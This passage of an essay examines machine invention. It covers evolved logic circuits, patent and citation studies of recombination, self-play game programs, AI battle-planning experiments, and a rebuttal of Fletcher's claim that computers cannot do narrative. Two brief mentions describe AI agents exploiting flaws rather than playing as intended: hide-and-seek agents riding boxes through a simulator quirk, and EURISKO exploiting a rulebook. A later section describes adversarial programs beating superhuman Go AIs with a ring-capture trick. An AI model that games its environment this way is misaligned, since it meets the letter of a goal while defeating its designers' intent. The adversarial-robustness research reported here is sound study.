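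Arthur and Polak gave the program a list of needs, such as negating a value, comparing two numbers and adding two numbers. Each need was a truth table, which lists the correct output for every possible input. At each step the program randomly picked between 2 and 12 components, randomly wired them together and compared the circuit's outputs with the truth tables. It kept a circuit that came closer to meeting some need than any existing circuit did, or that did the same job with fewer parts. It could then use that circuit as a single component in later combinations.

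The program could therefore build on partial successes. It kept one circuit that got two of the three output bits of a 2-bit adder right, and a later circuit added the parts that corrected the third. Long stretches passed with little progress before a useful component appeared and several others followed. Soon after the program found a circuit for OR with two inputs, for instance, it found versions with three, four and five inputs.

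The most impressive product was an 8-bit adder. It has 16 inputs, eight for each of the two numbers, and 9 outputs, eight for the sum and one for the carry. There are 2^589,824 possible functions with that many inputs and outputs, which is more than 10^177,554.

1. Sixteen inputs, each 0 or 1, can form 2^16 = 65,536 patterns.
2. A truth table gives 9 output bits for each pattern, which makes 9 × 65,536 = 589,824 bits.
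3. Each of those bits can be 0 or 1, so there are 2^589,824 different tables, or about 10^177,554.

Only one of these functions is 8-bit addition, yet the program found a circuit for it within 64,000 steps when the list contained only needs relevant to adders.

The chance of building an adder by accident is certainly tiny, but it is not one in 10^177,554. Arthur calls that figure the number of possible circuits in *An Experiment in Evolution*, his popular account of the experiment, but it is the number of possible functions, and many different circuits can compute the same function. Random wiring also reaches some functions more often than others, because some take far fewer gates.

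Arthur and Polak's control experiment is more convincing. They removed the full adder, a small circuit that adds two bits and a carry, from the program's list of needs. Engineers chain full adders together to add longer numbers. Without the full adder on the list, the program failed to find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps, although a 2-bit adder has four inputs and three outputs and is therefore one of only 2^48, or about 280 trillion, possible functions. With the full adder on the list, the program solved a far larger problem in a fraction of the time.

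With the general list of needs, which included many functions irrelevant to addition, some runs took more than 675,000 steps to produce a 4-bit adder. The program got further in one area with narrow goals than with broad ones, but it built up a narrower library of components. It often failed to reach targets that were random truth tables, which usually lack the regular structure that lets a designer build an adder by repeating the same component.

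Enough NAND gates can produce any truth table, so all 10^177,554 functions are combinations of one existing piece, and recombination itself ruled none of them out. Which functions the program could reach in practice depended on how it searched and what it kept. Treating each useful circuit as one component also avoided AM's trouble with ever longer definitions. For example, an 8-bit adder is a very long arrangement of NAND gates but a short arrangement of full adders.

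But people supplied much of this success. Arthur and Polak knew how adders work and wrote the list of needs, including the stepping stones. They acknowledged that real needs don't come in a posted list and that engineers rarely combine parts at random, though they thought the economy usually signals its needs clearly. The program also had no phenomena to discover, because everything in its world followed from the behaviour of one gate. It could show that combination can achieve a lot, but it could not have produced anything like radar's new principle.

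### Patents and scientific papers

In *Invention as a combinatorial process*, Youn, Strumsky and colleagues (2015) studied United States patents from 1790 to 2010. Patent examiners labelled what was new in each invention with one or more of about 161,000 technology codes. For example, code 505/160 covers measuring or testing devices that use superconductors above a temperature of 30 kelvin. If one patent has codes A and B, a later patent with exactly the same codes reuses an existing combination, while a later patent with A and C would introduce a new one.

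Overall, 77% of the patents had at least two codes. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had only one, but by the end of the period the share had fallen to about 12%. Until around 1870, new codes appeared about as fast as new patents. After that, new codes appeared much more slowly, while new combinations kept pace with patents. Over almost the whole two centuries, about 60% of patents introduced a new combination of codes and 40% reused an old one. Youn and colleagues concluded that invention comes almost entirely from combining existing technologies. They also found far more reuse than a random search through the possible combinations would produce, which suggests that inventors are selective about what they combine.

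The inventions often combined closely related technologies. The patent on recombinant DNA, which they describe as an undeniable breakthrough, had 24 codes, 20 of them from the same broad class.

Uzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, looked for a similar pattern in 17.9 million scientific papers. For every pair of works in a paper's reference list, they noted which two journals the works came from. They then shuffled the citations between papers by computer, keeping the number of citations to and from each paper the same, and counted how often each pair of journals appeared by chance. They classed a pair as novel if it appeared less often in the real reference lists than in the shuffled ones.

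Most papers relied heavily on conventional pairings. In the 1990s, fewer than 3% had a typical pairing that was rarer than chance, and about 41% had a noticeable minority of such pairings. Uzzi and colleagues then calculated how many papers became "hits", defined as the top 5% by citations over the eight years after publication.

| Typical pairings in the paper | Hits per 100 papers, with some novel pairings | Hits per 100 papers, without them |
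|---|---|---|
| Highly conventional | 9.11 | 5.82 |
| Less conventional | 5.33 | 2.05 |

The most successful papers added a few unusual combinations to a very familiar base. Papers by three or more authors were 37.7% more likely than single-author papers to include unusual combinations. These are correlations, and citations measure how much attention a paper received rather than how inventive it was. Still, the pattern held across time periods and fields, and it fits the view that good scientific work depends on which ideas people combine as well as how different the ideas are.

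Both studies are weaker evidence that invention is only recombination, because their methods could hardly have found anything else. If an examiner describes an invention with two codes, it is recorded as a combination, whatever the inventor did. A paper with two references contains a pair of journals, even if its main idea came from neither. A new principle appears in the patent data only if examiners create a code for it. They also apply new codes to older patents that fit, so a technology that is new today may not have its code yet. This delay could hide some recent novelty, but it hardly explains a slowdown that began around 1870.

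Patent law also breaks inventions up before anyone counts them, because a patent covers one invention made of a few closely related technologies. An inventor can patent components of an aeroplane but not the aeroplane itself. The Wright brothers' "flying machine" patent of 1906, for example, covered a method of control. The count also gives a minor improvement the same weight as a device that opens up an industry, and Youn and colleagues say their research does not address the quality of inventions. New codes may be rare and still account for much of what matters, since a single captured phenomenon can supply parts for thousands of later patents.

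Uzzi and colleagues give an example of the same difficulty in science. Isaac Newton presented his laws of gravitation using accepted geometry, although the calculus he had recently developed was important in reaching them. Scientists often present a novel idea in conventional terms so that others will accept it. A measure based on references would pick up the conventional material and could miss the new principle.

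Some economists distinguish recombination from fundamental novelty. Teng, at Yale, asks whether recombining old ideas crowds out fundamentally novel ones and slows progress. The question makes sense only if some ideas are more than recombinations. Psychologists have sometimes treated all creative ideas as combinations. *Scientific Creativity*, a 2021 review, cites an analysis of 100 breakthrough discoveries and 100 historic inventions that explained every one as a combination. The review adds that even discoveries Boden would call transformational, such as Einstein's special theory of relativity, combine representations of various kinds.

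A result of 200 out of 200 suggests that this definition is too loose to exclude anything, just like one that counts letters as pieces. A critic of AI needs a stricter definition, perhaps Arthur's test of a new principle, but most human patents would probably fail that test too.

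## Tactics that machines found by playing, 1992 to 2026

Machine invention is easier to look for in games than in patents or citations. Players record their moves, so researchers can check whether a line of play has appeared before, and the game's result gives some evidence of whether the line was good. Many game programs also learn through self-play, which comes closer than almost any other method to trying combinations and reinforcing the ones that win.

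### TD-Gammon and the backgammon opening

In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, built TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned to judge backgammon positions by playing against itself. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes the procedure.

1. For each legal move, the network estimates how the game is likely to end from the resulting position.
2. The program plays the move with the best estimate for the player whose turn it is, then does the same for the other player.
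3. After each move, the training procedure adjusts the network so that its estimate for the earlier position comes closer to its estimate for the later one.
4. At the end of the game, the actual result takes the place of the later estimate.

Write Y(t) for the estimate of White's chances at step t, and w(t) for the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. The change in the weights is

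w(t+1) − w(t) = α · [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] · Σ λ^(t−k) · ∇Y(k),

where the sum runs from k = 1 to k = t. Here ∇Y(k) is the direction in which to change the weights to raise the estimate for position k, and α is a small number that keeps each adjustment small. The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the correction reaches earlier positions. Suppose that White's estimated chance of winning drops from 60% to 50%. Training then lowers the estimate for the earlier of the two positions. If λ is 0.5, the position before that counts half as much in the correction, and the one before that a quarter. Over many games, the effects of winning and losing spread back to moves made long before the end.

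The network started with random weights, so it played very badly at first. Some of its early games lasted thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in a normal game. Within a few thousand games, it had learned to hit its opponent's exposed checkers and protect its own. After 200,000 games, a version given only the checkers' locations played about as well as Neurogammon, an earlier program that Tesauro had trained on games by experts.

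TD-Gammon then changed how people open the game. For 30 years, experts who rolled 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 had almost always "slotted", moving a single checker to a valuable point where it might be hit. In 1992 the former world champion Bill Robertie published an analysis in which TD-Gammon played out the position thousands of times with different dice. Slotting came out worse than "splitting", a safer move with one of the two checkers furthest from home. A few top players tried splitting and did well in tournaments. By 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from tournaments.

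Splitting had always been legal and easy to see, but TD-Gammon produced a better estimate of its value. Tesauro had given that version of the program hand-designed features that captured expert ideas about backgammon, though the experts behind those ideas had preferred the other move.

### Move 37 and a program with no human games

Go is harder for a computer than backgammon because it has far more possible positions. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, trying to surround territory. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo uses one neural network to propose moves and another to predict the winner, and combines them with a search through possible continuations. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo on thousands of expert games and then had it play against versions of itself.

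In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game startled the commentators. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo five months earlier, said the move went against all conventional teaching, according to Google Arts & Culture. AlphaGo had calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it.

That figure measures how unusual the move was, and a terrible move could have been just as unlikely. But it shows that AlphaGo was not copying the experts it had trained on, because a program that always played their most probable move would have played something else. Google gives the same odds, 1 in 10,000, for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which helped him to his only win.

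Lee had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, but move 37 changed his mind. "Surely, AlphaGo is creative", he said. Ten years later, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis still called the move a "creative play" (Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*). Hassabis has an obvious interest in describing it that way, but Lee had less reason to praise AlphaGo because he had just lost to it.

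AlphaZero began with only the rules, whereas its predecessor AlphaGo had started from human games. A critic could therefore call AlphaGo's new moves variations on human ones, but not AlphaZero's. Before each move, AlphaZero searches through continuations, using its neural network to choose which to follow. Training then adjusts the network to favour the moves that came out best in the search and to predict the winner more accurately. The improved network guides a better search, which provides better moves to learn from.

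AlphaZero reached a superhuman level in chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from its network, although it was not trained on human games. These concepts were new only to AlphaZero, so they would not count as innovation by the stricter standard. But they show that a program can arrive at ideas about chess without taking them from people.

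### Hide-and-seek with boxes and ramps

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI extended self-play from board games to a simulated physical world in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). Two teams of agents played hide-and-seek among walls, boxes and ramps, and could move the boxes and ramps or lock them in place. At each moment, the hiders gained a point if they were all out of sight and lost one if any of them was visible. The seekers scored the opposite, and neither team was rewarded for using objects.

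The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes. The seekers learned to climb over the barricades with ramps, so the hiders began locking or removing the ramps before the seekers could move. The seekers then learned to climb a ramp onto a box and ride the box to the hiders' shelter, which was possible because the simulator let an agent move a box while standing on it. Finally, the hiders learned to lock the boxes too. The researchers had not known that their simulated world allowed some of these strategies.

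The hide-and-seek agents' use of ramps is in one respect closer to invention than a move in Go is. The rules of hide-and-seek don't specify what a ramp is for, so the agents had to find a use for it, much as Usher's chimpanzees found a use for a stick. But the agents needed hundreds of millions of rounds of trial and error, which is not what Usher meant by an act of insight. Riding on boxes also exploited a quirk of the simulator, as EURISKO's fleets had exploited flaws in a rulebook.

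### Whether people learned anything

If experts play better after learning a tactic from a program, the program had something to teach them. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, looked for evidence of such learning in 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a superhuman open-source program, to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with KataGo's own choice. They also identified the move at which each game first departed from all earlier games in the records.

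The quality of human moves changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory and then rose sharply. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game. By the study's figures, the first new move in a game was about 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves before superhuman programs arrived, and only about 0.09 points worse afterwards.

Shin and colleagues tested whether the players had simply memorised the programs' moves. They removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, and the rest still showed the improvement. They also added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the records, dated as if they had come before AlphaGo's victory. If players had been copying such games, their moves should no longer have counted as new, but the rise in novelty hardly changed. These are good tests, although they can't establish that novelty caused the improvement.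 KataGo also rated the moves, so a player who picked up its style would score better. This problem is less serious because KataGo is much stronger than the players whose moves it rated.

A later study, *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026), complicates the timing. It measured strategic tension, meaning how strongly the fates of different groups of stones and contested areas depend on one another. The researchers used KataGo to predict who would control each point, added a stone at random, and recorded which areas' predictions shifted together. Tension in professional games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, began to rise after 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then stayed high. Professionals now play at close to the programs' level of tension.

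Cerioli and colleagues attribute the change to learning from AI, and note that the early rise in tension coincided with programs such as Crazy Stone. But Go programs still played at amateur level then, and professionals seem unlikely to have learned much from them. Players probably made some of the shift on their own. General improvement doesn't explain it, because tension falls as skill rises among human players.

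Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, they tried to extract new ideas from AlphaZero and teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. They looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that were stronger along the line of play AlphaZero preferred than along lines it rejected, and called each such pattern a concept.

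Schut and colleagues kept only those of these concepts that could teach another network to choose better moves in similar positions, which removed 97.6% of them. They then discarded 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's games did not represent the concept consistently better than human games did.

Each grandmaster attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Together, the four solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. One improved from 0 out of 12 to 5 out of 12, while the one with the best initial score went only from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

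The study tested four grandmasters on a few puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. The grandmasters may also have learned to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues thought this less likely in such experienced players, who search for unobvious ideas all the time, but a comparison group that studied unrelated puzzles would have been better evidence.

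In one position, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the black king's position. In the line AlphaZero calculated, White could then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, usually a bad trade, and come out ahead. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

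Players already knew how to provoke a weakness and sacrifice a queen. Schut and colleagues thought the idea was surprising because it combined the two. If familiar chess motifs count as the existing parts, AlphaZero was recombining them, and the result was new to some of the best players in the world.

### What the fixed rules leave out

In Boden's terms, the board-game discoveries are exploratory. People had fixed the rules, and the programs searched for better moves within them. AlphaZero, for example, had no way to propose changes to the game of chess itself.

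Playing something new is also easy in these games. Shin and colleagues found that 99% of opening sequences in professional Go are new to the records by the 21st move, so even a weak player produces a game that nobody has played before. To count as an invention, a tactic therefore has to be good as well as new, and it has to be larger than a single move, such as a plan or a general preference that other players can reuse. Splitting in backgammon meets both conditions. Move 37 is a less clear case because it was one move in one position, although players have studied it ever since.

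None of this distinguishes the programs from their human opponents. Lee's move 78 also obeyed rules that he had not made, and nobody calls it just a rearrangement of stones. A tactic is normally a way to win within constraints that somebody else has set. If tactics in games count, the statement that AI can never innovate tactics is false. Fletcher describes the method as mixing pieces and labelling the results as good or bad. That is a fairly accurate account of self-play, but it doesn't follow that self-play can't produce new tactics.

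### Simple strategies that beat superhuman programs

A stronger objection is that the programs do not understand their own games very well. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program that learned to exploit KataGo. Unlike a program trained by ordinary self-play, it practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo. It was not generally a strong player, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) reports that human amateurs easily beat programs of this kind.

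In Go, players capture a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacking program gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo misjudges how much danger the ring is in. People who know the trick can teach a novice to avoid it. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

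Developers have tried to fix this, with partial success. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences by training new attackers against each.

- KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to its training. The resulting networks defended well against the original attacker, but a new one beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games, even when KataGo used a very large search of 65,536 steps per move. Another attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 network, at a much smaller search, by inducing it to give away two stones for nothing.
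- Tseng and colleagues put KataGo through nine rounds of alternating attack and defence. The last attacker in the series still won 42% of games against the large search. A separate attacker won 81% against a smaller search, after training with less than 5% of the computing that the defender had used.
- They also replaced the type of neural network inside the program, in case the old design was to blame. The new version lost to ring attacks too.

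The defences made attacks harder and less reliable, particularly when KataGo searched for longer, but newly trained attackers still beat all of them. No published defence seems to have withstood such attackers by December 2026.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause, because a program that meets only an opponent with its own habits may never reach the positions that would expose its mistakes. Tesauro warned of this in 1995. He thought the dice helped TD-Gammon by forcing it into varied positions, and that in a game without dice, a program might settle on a "horrible strategy" that worked only against itself.

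This is strong evidence that winning at Go does not require a general understanding of Go. It is weaker evidence against machine invention, because a program found the ring attack through reinforcement learning. The attack beat the strongest players in existence, and a person then learned it from the machine.

### Plans for situations without fixed rules

Self-play depends on a simulator that can run huge numbers of games and determine who won each one. Tesauro pointed out that a program learning to trade in a financial market might have only a fixed amount of past data. Military planners face a similar limit, and worse, nobody can list all the legal moves in a war, the enemy may do something that no simulator includes, and people may disagree about what counts as winning. Fletcher's claims about soldiers concern such uncertain conditions.

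In 2025 the US Air Force compared software with military staff in a series of planning experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the second experiment, the task was to choose the best available weapon for each target, and developers had two weeks to build their tools. According to Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the software answered in less than ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as people working alone, and was about as accurate as they were.

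Major General Robert Claude gave a more cautious account of the same experiment. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he said that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. He added that not all of the software's plans would have worked. The mistakes were subtle, such as overlooking which sensor a weapon needs in certain weather. The two accounts are compatible if people made about as many mistakes as the software, but a commander with thousands of options has more plans to check.

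The third experiment, in September 2025, involved broader problems, such as moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting ship. American, Canadian and British personnel worked on them, as did software tools from six companies and an Air Force team. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took about 19 minutes to produce their plans, 48% of which were viable and tactically valid. The software could produce a plan in under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were valid.

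The comparison favoured the software in several ways. The 97% is for the best tool, while the 48% is for the people as a whole. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the team behind the experiments, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) that the organisers deliberately put the staff under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing material, which people tended to forget under pressure. The company behind the best tool had reworked all of it into a form its software could use. Human operators also had to add the effects of weather by hand, because the simulation did not fully include them.

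These experiments measured the speed, number and validity of plans. A valid plan can be routine, and the published results do not measure whether any plan was new to an experienced officer or how it would fare against an enemy who adapted. The experiments are better evidence that software can assemble workable plans from a briefing than that it can invent a tactic. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that can be carried out.

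## Fletcher's argument that computers cannot innovate or tell stories, 2021 to 2026

Fletcher thinks planning software will never learn to invent tactics, because computer hardware prevents it. He believes that brain cells and computer circuits carry out different physical operations. He spent four years in a neurophysiology laboratory before taking a doctorate in literature at Yale. His main article, "Why Computers Will Never Read (or Write) Literature", appeared in the journal *Narrative* in January 2021, and in its subtitle he claims to offer a logical proof. A version for general readers, "Why Computers Will Never Write Good Novels", followed in *Nautilus* in February.

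### From logic gates to novels

In Fletcher's history of the computer, Aristotle reduced logic to three operations: AND, OR and NOT. In 1854 the mathematician George Boole turned them into an algebra of zeros and ones. In 1937 Claude Shannon, then a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, realised that electrical switches could carry out Boole's algebra. Modern processors still do this with the logic gates that make up the arithmetic logic unit (ALU).

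1. All of a computer's thinking happens in its ALU, which can run only AND, OR and NOT.
2. These operations are equations of the form "A equals Z". An equation means the same in both directions and has no past or future.
3. Causes come before their effects and do not run backwards, so a computer can represent correlations but not causes.
4. A neuron passes signals in one direction only. A connection from neuron A to neuron Z is therefore the brain thinking "A causes Z".
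5. Narrative consists of chains of causes and effects.
6. Brains can therefore produce narrative, and no computer ever will, whatever its software or data.

Fletcher counts plans, scientific hypotheses, business proposals and military tactics as narratives, so his conclusion covers far more than fiction. He predicted that no computer would "ever pen a short story" and said the best computers could do was "spit out word soups".

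Fletcher's argument does not depend on computers lacking consciousness. In the Nautilus interview *Literature Should Be Taught Like Science* (2021), he called the argument "completely mechanical" and left open whether computers might be conscious. According to Singularity's *Why Storytelling Will Prevent AI Dominance* (2023), he holds that even a sentient, infinitely powerful computer could never innovate.

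In his talk of September 2021, Fletcher argued instead from AI's method, saying that it only mixes existing pieces and labels the results. The two arguments can fail separately, because a computer that invented a tactic by some other method would refute the argument from hardware without showing that mixing and labelling can produce one. If tactics in games count, the backgammon program that overturned 30 years of opening play is evidence against both arguments, because it learned by trial and reward on ordinary chips.

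### Direction in circuits and in neurons

Fletcher's premise about equations rests on confusing a logic gate with the equation that describes it. An engineer can write the behaviour of an AND gate as Z = A AND B and swap the two sides on paper, but in the circuit the input voltages always set the output voltage, not the reverse. Nor can the inputs always be calculated from the output. If an AND gate's output is 0, its inputs may have been 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0.

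William Benzon, who has written about computing and literature since the 1970s, made a similar point on his blog, New Savanna. Signals enter an ALU on one side and the result leaves on the other. Benzon wrote that if causal thinking requires only one-way signals, the ALU seems to qualify.

Logic is not always reversible either. "If it is raining, the street is wet" does not imply that if the street is wet, it is raining. An if-then statement therefore has a direction, although Fletcher is right that it is not by itself a statement about causes.

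Nor do computers lack a past. Two NOR gates, each of which outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 0, can store a bit if each gate's output feeds into the other. Write Q(t) for the stored bit at time t, S for an input that sets it to 1, and R for an input that resets it to 0. As long as S and R are never both 1,

Q(t+1) = S OR (Q(t) AND NOT R).

When S and R are both 0, the circuit keeps whatever it held before, so the same inputs can give different outputs depending on what happened earlier. To illustrate how simple logic is, Fletcher and Benveniste (2025) mention in *Narrative Creativity* that the computer that guided the Apollo astronauts to the Moon contained only NOR gates. But that computer had to use stored information about the past to track a moving spacecraft, and it had to predict what firing the engine would do.

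Fletcher anticipated some of this in replies he added to the Nautilus essay. He granted that a computer's parts exist in time and work by cause and effect, but insisted that the procedures they run belong to a timeless mathematical present. His reply therefore depends on what the signals represent, not on which way they travel.

That answer undermines his premise about neurons. If the direction of a physical signal is enough to make a thought causal, then logic gates meet the requirement too. Otherwise, Fletcher has to find some other feature of neurons that explains how people think about causes. Benzon pointed out that night reliably follows day although day does not cause night. He also quoted the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built and asked whether the brain is supposed to store its long chain of characters as a row of linked neurons. A fly's neurons also pass signals one way,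 so one-way firing alone cannot explain why people can write business plans.

What Fletcher says about another hardware difference is hard to reconcile with his conclusion. Transistors are either on or off, whereas neurons can respond by degrees. He calls this difference basically irrelevant because statistical methods let computers imitate shades of grey. He therefore accepts that software can represent something that individual switches lack. Causal direction is easier to represent than shades of grey, since a program can store the claim that fire causes smoke as the ordered pair (fire, smoke), which differs from (smoke, fire).

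Storing an arrow is much easier than knowing which arrows are correct, though, and here Fletcher has a better case.

### Toothpaste, toothbrushes and Judea Pearl

Fletcher relies mainly on Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed Bayesian networks and a mathematics for reasoning about causes. Bayesian networks are diagrams of how variables depend on one another. Fletcher credits Pearl with a proof that a computer's arithmetic logic unit (ALU) cannot perform causal reasoning. Fletcher gives the example of a shopper, Bob, who buys toothpaste and then a toothbrush. The first purchase did not cause the second, because Bob bought both to have clean teeth. Fletcher writes that a computer cannot grasp the difference between one purchase causing the other and both having the same cause.

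An invented example shows what is right and wrong in this. Suppose that half of 1,000 shoppers want clean teeth. Of that half, 80% buy toothpaste and 70% buy a toothbrush. Of the other half, 20% buy toothpaste and 10% buy a toothbrush. Within each half, buying one product doesn't change the chance of buying the other.

| | Buy toothpaste | Toothbrush buyers among them | Do not buy toothpaste | Toothbrush buyers among them |
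|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want clean teeth (500) | 400 | 280 | 100 | 70 |
| Do not (500) | 100 | 10 | 400 | 40 |
| All (1,000) | 500 | 290 | 500 | 110 |

58% of toothpaste buyers also buy a toothbrush, compared with 22% of everyone else. A shopkeeper who saw only these percentages might give away toothpaste to sell more toothbrushes.

That would be an intervention, which means setting a variable by acting on the world and not just observing its value. Free toothpaste does not change who wants clean teeth. The share who buy a toothbrush when everyone gets toothpaste is therefore

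P(toothbrush | do(toothpaste)) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40.

If the shop took toothpaste off its shelves, the share would also be 40%. The giveaway would have no effect.

A spreadsheet can do this sum on a processor built from logic gates. Fletcher calls Pearl's causal calculus brilliant but says it "can't ever be run on a computer ALU", which is wrong for calculations like this one.

However, the spreadsheet gives the right answer only because somebody specified that the wish for clean teeth causes both purchases. Other causal diagrams fit the table equally well. In one, owning toothpaste makes people want clean teeth, and that wish leads them to buy a toothbrush. If that diagram were correct, giving everyone toothpaste would raise toothbrush buying to 58%. No quantity of sales records, even with the shoppers' wishes included, could show which of the two diagrams is correct.

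This limit on what can be inferred from observations has nothing to do with logic gates, since a person who had only the table would face it too. People do better because they already know something about teeth and shopping, or because they can experiment. The shop could give free toothpaste to a randomly chosen half of its customers and see whether they buy more toothbrushes. An online shop's software could run this trial by itself.

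Observations can sometimes determine part of a causal diagram. Suppose that rain and a sprinkler each wet a lawn, and that the sprinkler runs on a timer regardless of the weather. Rain and the sprinkler are then unrelated overall, but among days when the lawn is wet, the sprinkler is more likely to have run if it did not rain. Statistical programs search for this pattern and draw arrows from the two causes to the effect. They have to assume that the pattern is not a coincidence, and hidden causes can make the arrows wrong.

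By 2025 the argument was stronger. Fletcher and Benveniste accept that software can calculate the effects of interventions once it has a causal diagram, and can test one diagram against another. They deny that it can invent the diagram, because experts have to choose the variables and supply the first assumptions. This fairly describes how people mostly use causal software, and it identifies a hard problem. A shop's sales records don't include customers' wish for clean teeth, for example, and somebody has to think of that wish before anyone can measure it. But this describes existing methods, and the claim that the limit is permanent still depends on the argument about equations.

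Fletcher and Benveniste also say that the philosopher Bertrand Russell formally proved the limit in a 1912 paper. In a note elsewhere in the same book, they describe that paper differently, saying that Russell declared causation non-existent because logic could not prove it. If that were a reason to deny that computers can think causally, it would be an equally good reason to deny that people can.

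### The exchange in *Narrative*

Jon Chun and Katherine Elkins of Kenyon College disputed Fletcher's argument in "What the Rise of AI Means for Narrative Studies", published in *Narrative* in January 2022. Fletcher replied in the same issue with "Why Computer AI Will Never Do What We Imagine It Can". That title extended his claim well beyond literature.

Benzon (2022), in *Can computers do narrative?*, discussed all three articles and took neither side, because he thought nobody understood narrative well enough, in neural or computational terms, for the debate to make progress. In 1976 he and a colleague, David Hays, had imagined a program named Prospero that could read a Shakespeare play in some interesting sense. Benzon privately expected it within about 20 years, but 40 years later nothing like it existed. Even so, he wanted researchers to stop drawing boundaries and do some real work.

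This verdict on the supposed proof seems right, because proving that computers cannot do narrative would require a precise account of what doing narrative involves, and nobody has one. But Fletcher also made predictions about short stories and television scripts, and readers can check those predictions without a theory of narrative.

Elkins has since moved part of the way towards Fletcher's view. In *AI University in Ruins* (2024), Elkins judged that AI did not match the most original human thinkers but was on its way to automating more typical levels of creativity. In *Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?* (2026), Elkins argues that language models struggle to write fiction despite being trained on enormous amounts of it. The first of three difficulties Elkins lists is "narrative causation", a plot logic that requires events to feel surprising, among other things. Elkins now agrees with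 Fletcher that causation in plots is a weak point, but sees it as a challenge for current architectures, which engineers can replace, whereas Fletcher considers it a permanent limit of computers.

### Why language models appear to tell stories

The prediction that no computer would write a short story did not last long. In June 2025 Project Narrative (2025), the institute at Ohio State where Fletcher works, devoted a podcast episode to a story that an OpenAI system wrote when prompted for a metafictional literary short story about AI and grief. The institute's director, James Phelan, usually discusses a short narrative with a guest, and Stefan Iversen of Aarhus University, the guest for this episode, chose the OpenAI story. The choice suggests that they found the text coherent enough to discuss as a story, though not necessarily that it was good.

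Fletcher and Benveniste had published a reply to this kind of example a few months earlier. They acknowledged that large language models can write stories, explain why events in them happen, and rewrite them with new events. They said this was because engineers had "heavily hand-coded" the models with ready-made story structures, so the models merely put conventional plots into fresh language.

This description of how the models work is mistaken. Engineers write the training program, and people write or rate sample answers during later training, which affects the style of the results. But a model learns about plots from the text it trains on, and no programmer enters a list of plots for it to fill in. The description fits BRUTUS much better than ChatGPT, because BRUTUS's makers wrote its story outlines by hand.

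A note in the same book gives a more plausible explanation, taken from a 2023 comment by Pearl. Language models are trained on a huge number of sentences in which people explain causes, and they recombine those sentences. On this view, a model can produce the reason Bob bought a toothbrush only because people have written about wanting clean teeth. That could well be true of toothbrushes, but testing the general claim requires a case where nobody has written the explanation down, such as a new scientific hypothesis that turns out to be correct.

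Fletcher and Benveniste also contrast language models with chess programs, which get better by playing against themselves. Language models get worse when developers train them on text the models generated. Fletcher and Benveniste conclude that computers cannot recognise a successful new creation, and that language models are therefore "plagiarists, not creatives".

The comparison weakens the argument from hardware, because chess programs run on the same logic gates as language models. The gates therefore cannot explain why one kind of program teaches itself and the other does not. The relevant difference is that a chess game, unlike a story, ends in a clear result. The evidence about decline also doesn't apply to every way of reusing a model's output. Training a model on everything it writes is very different from using reinforcement learning to favour its better attempts. A language model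 can learn from its own work much as a chess program does if there is a reliable way to score that work, such as running a set of tests on a computer program it has written, but nobody has an equally reliable way to score novels.

### What the creativity training shows

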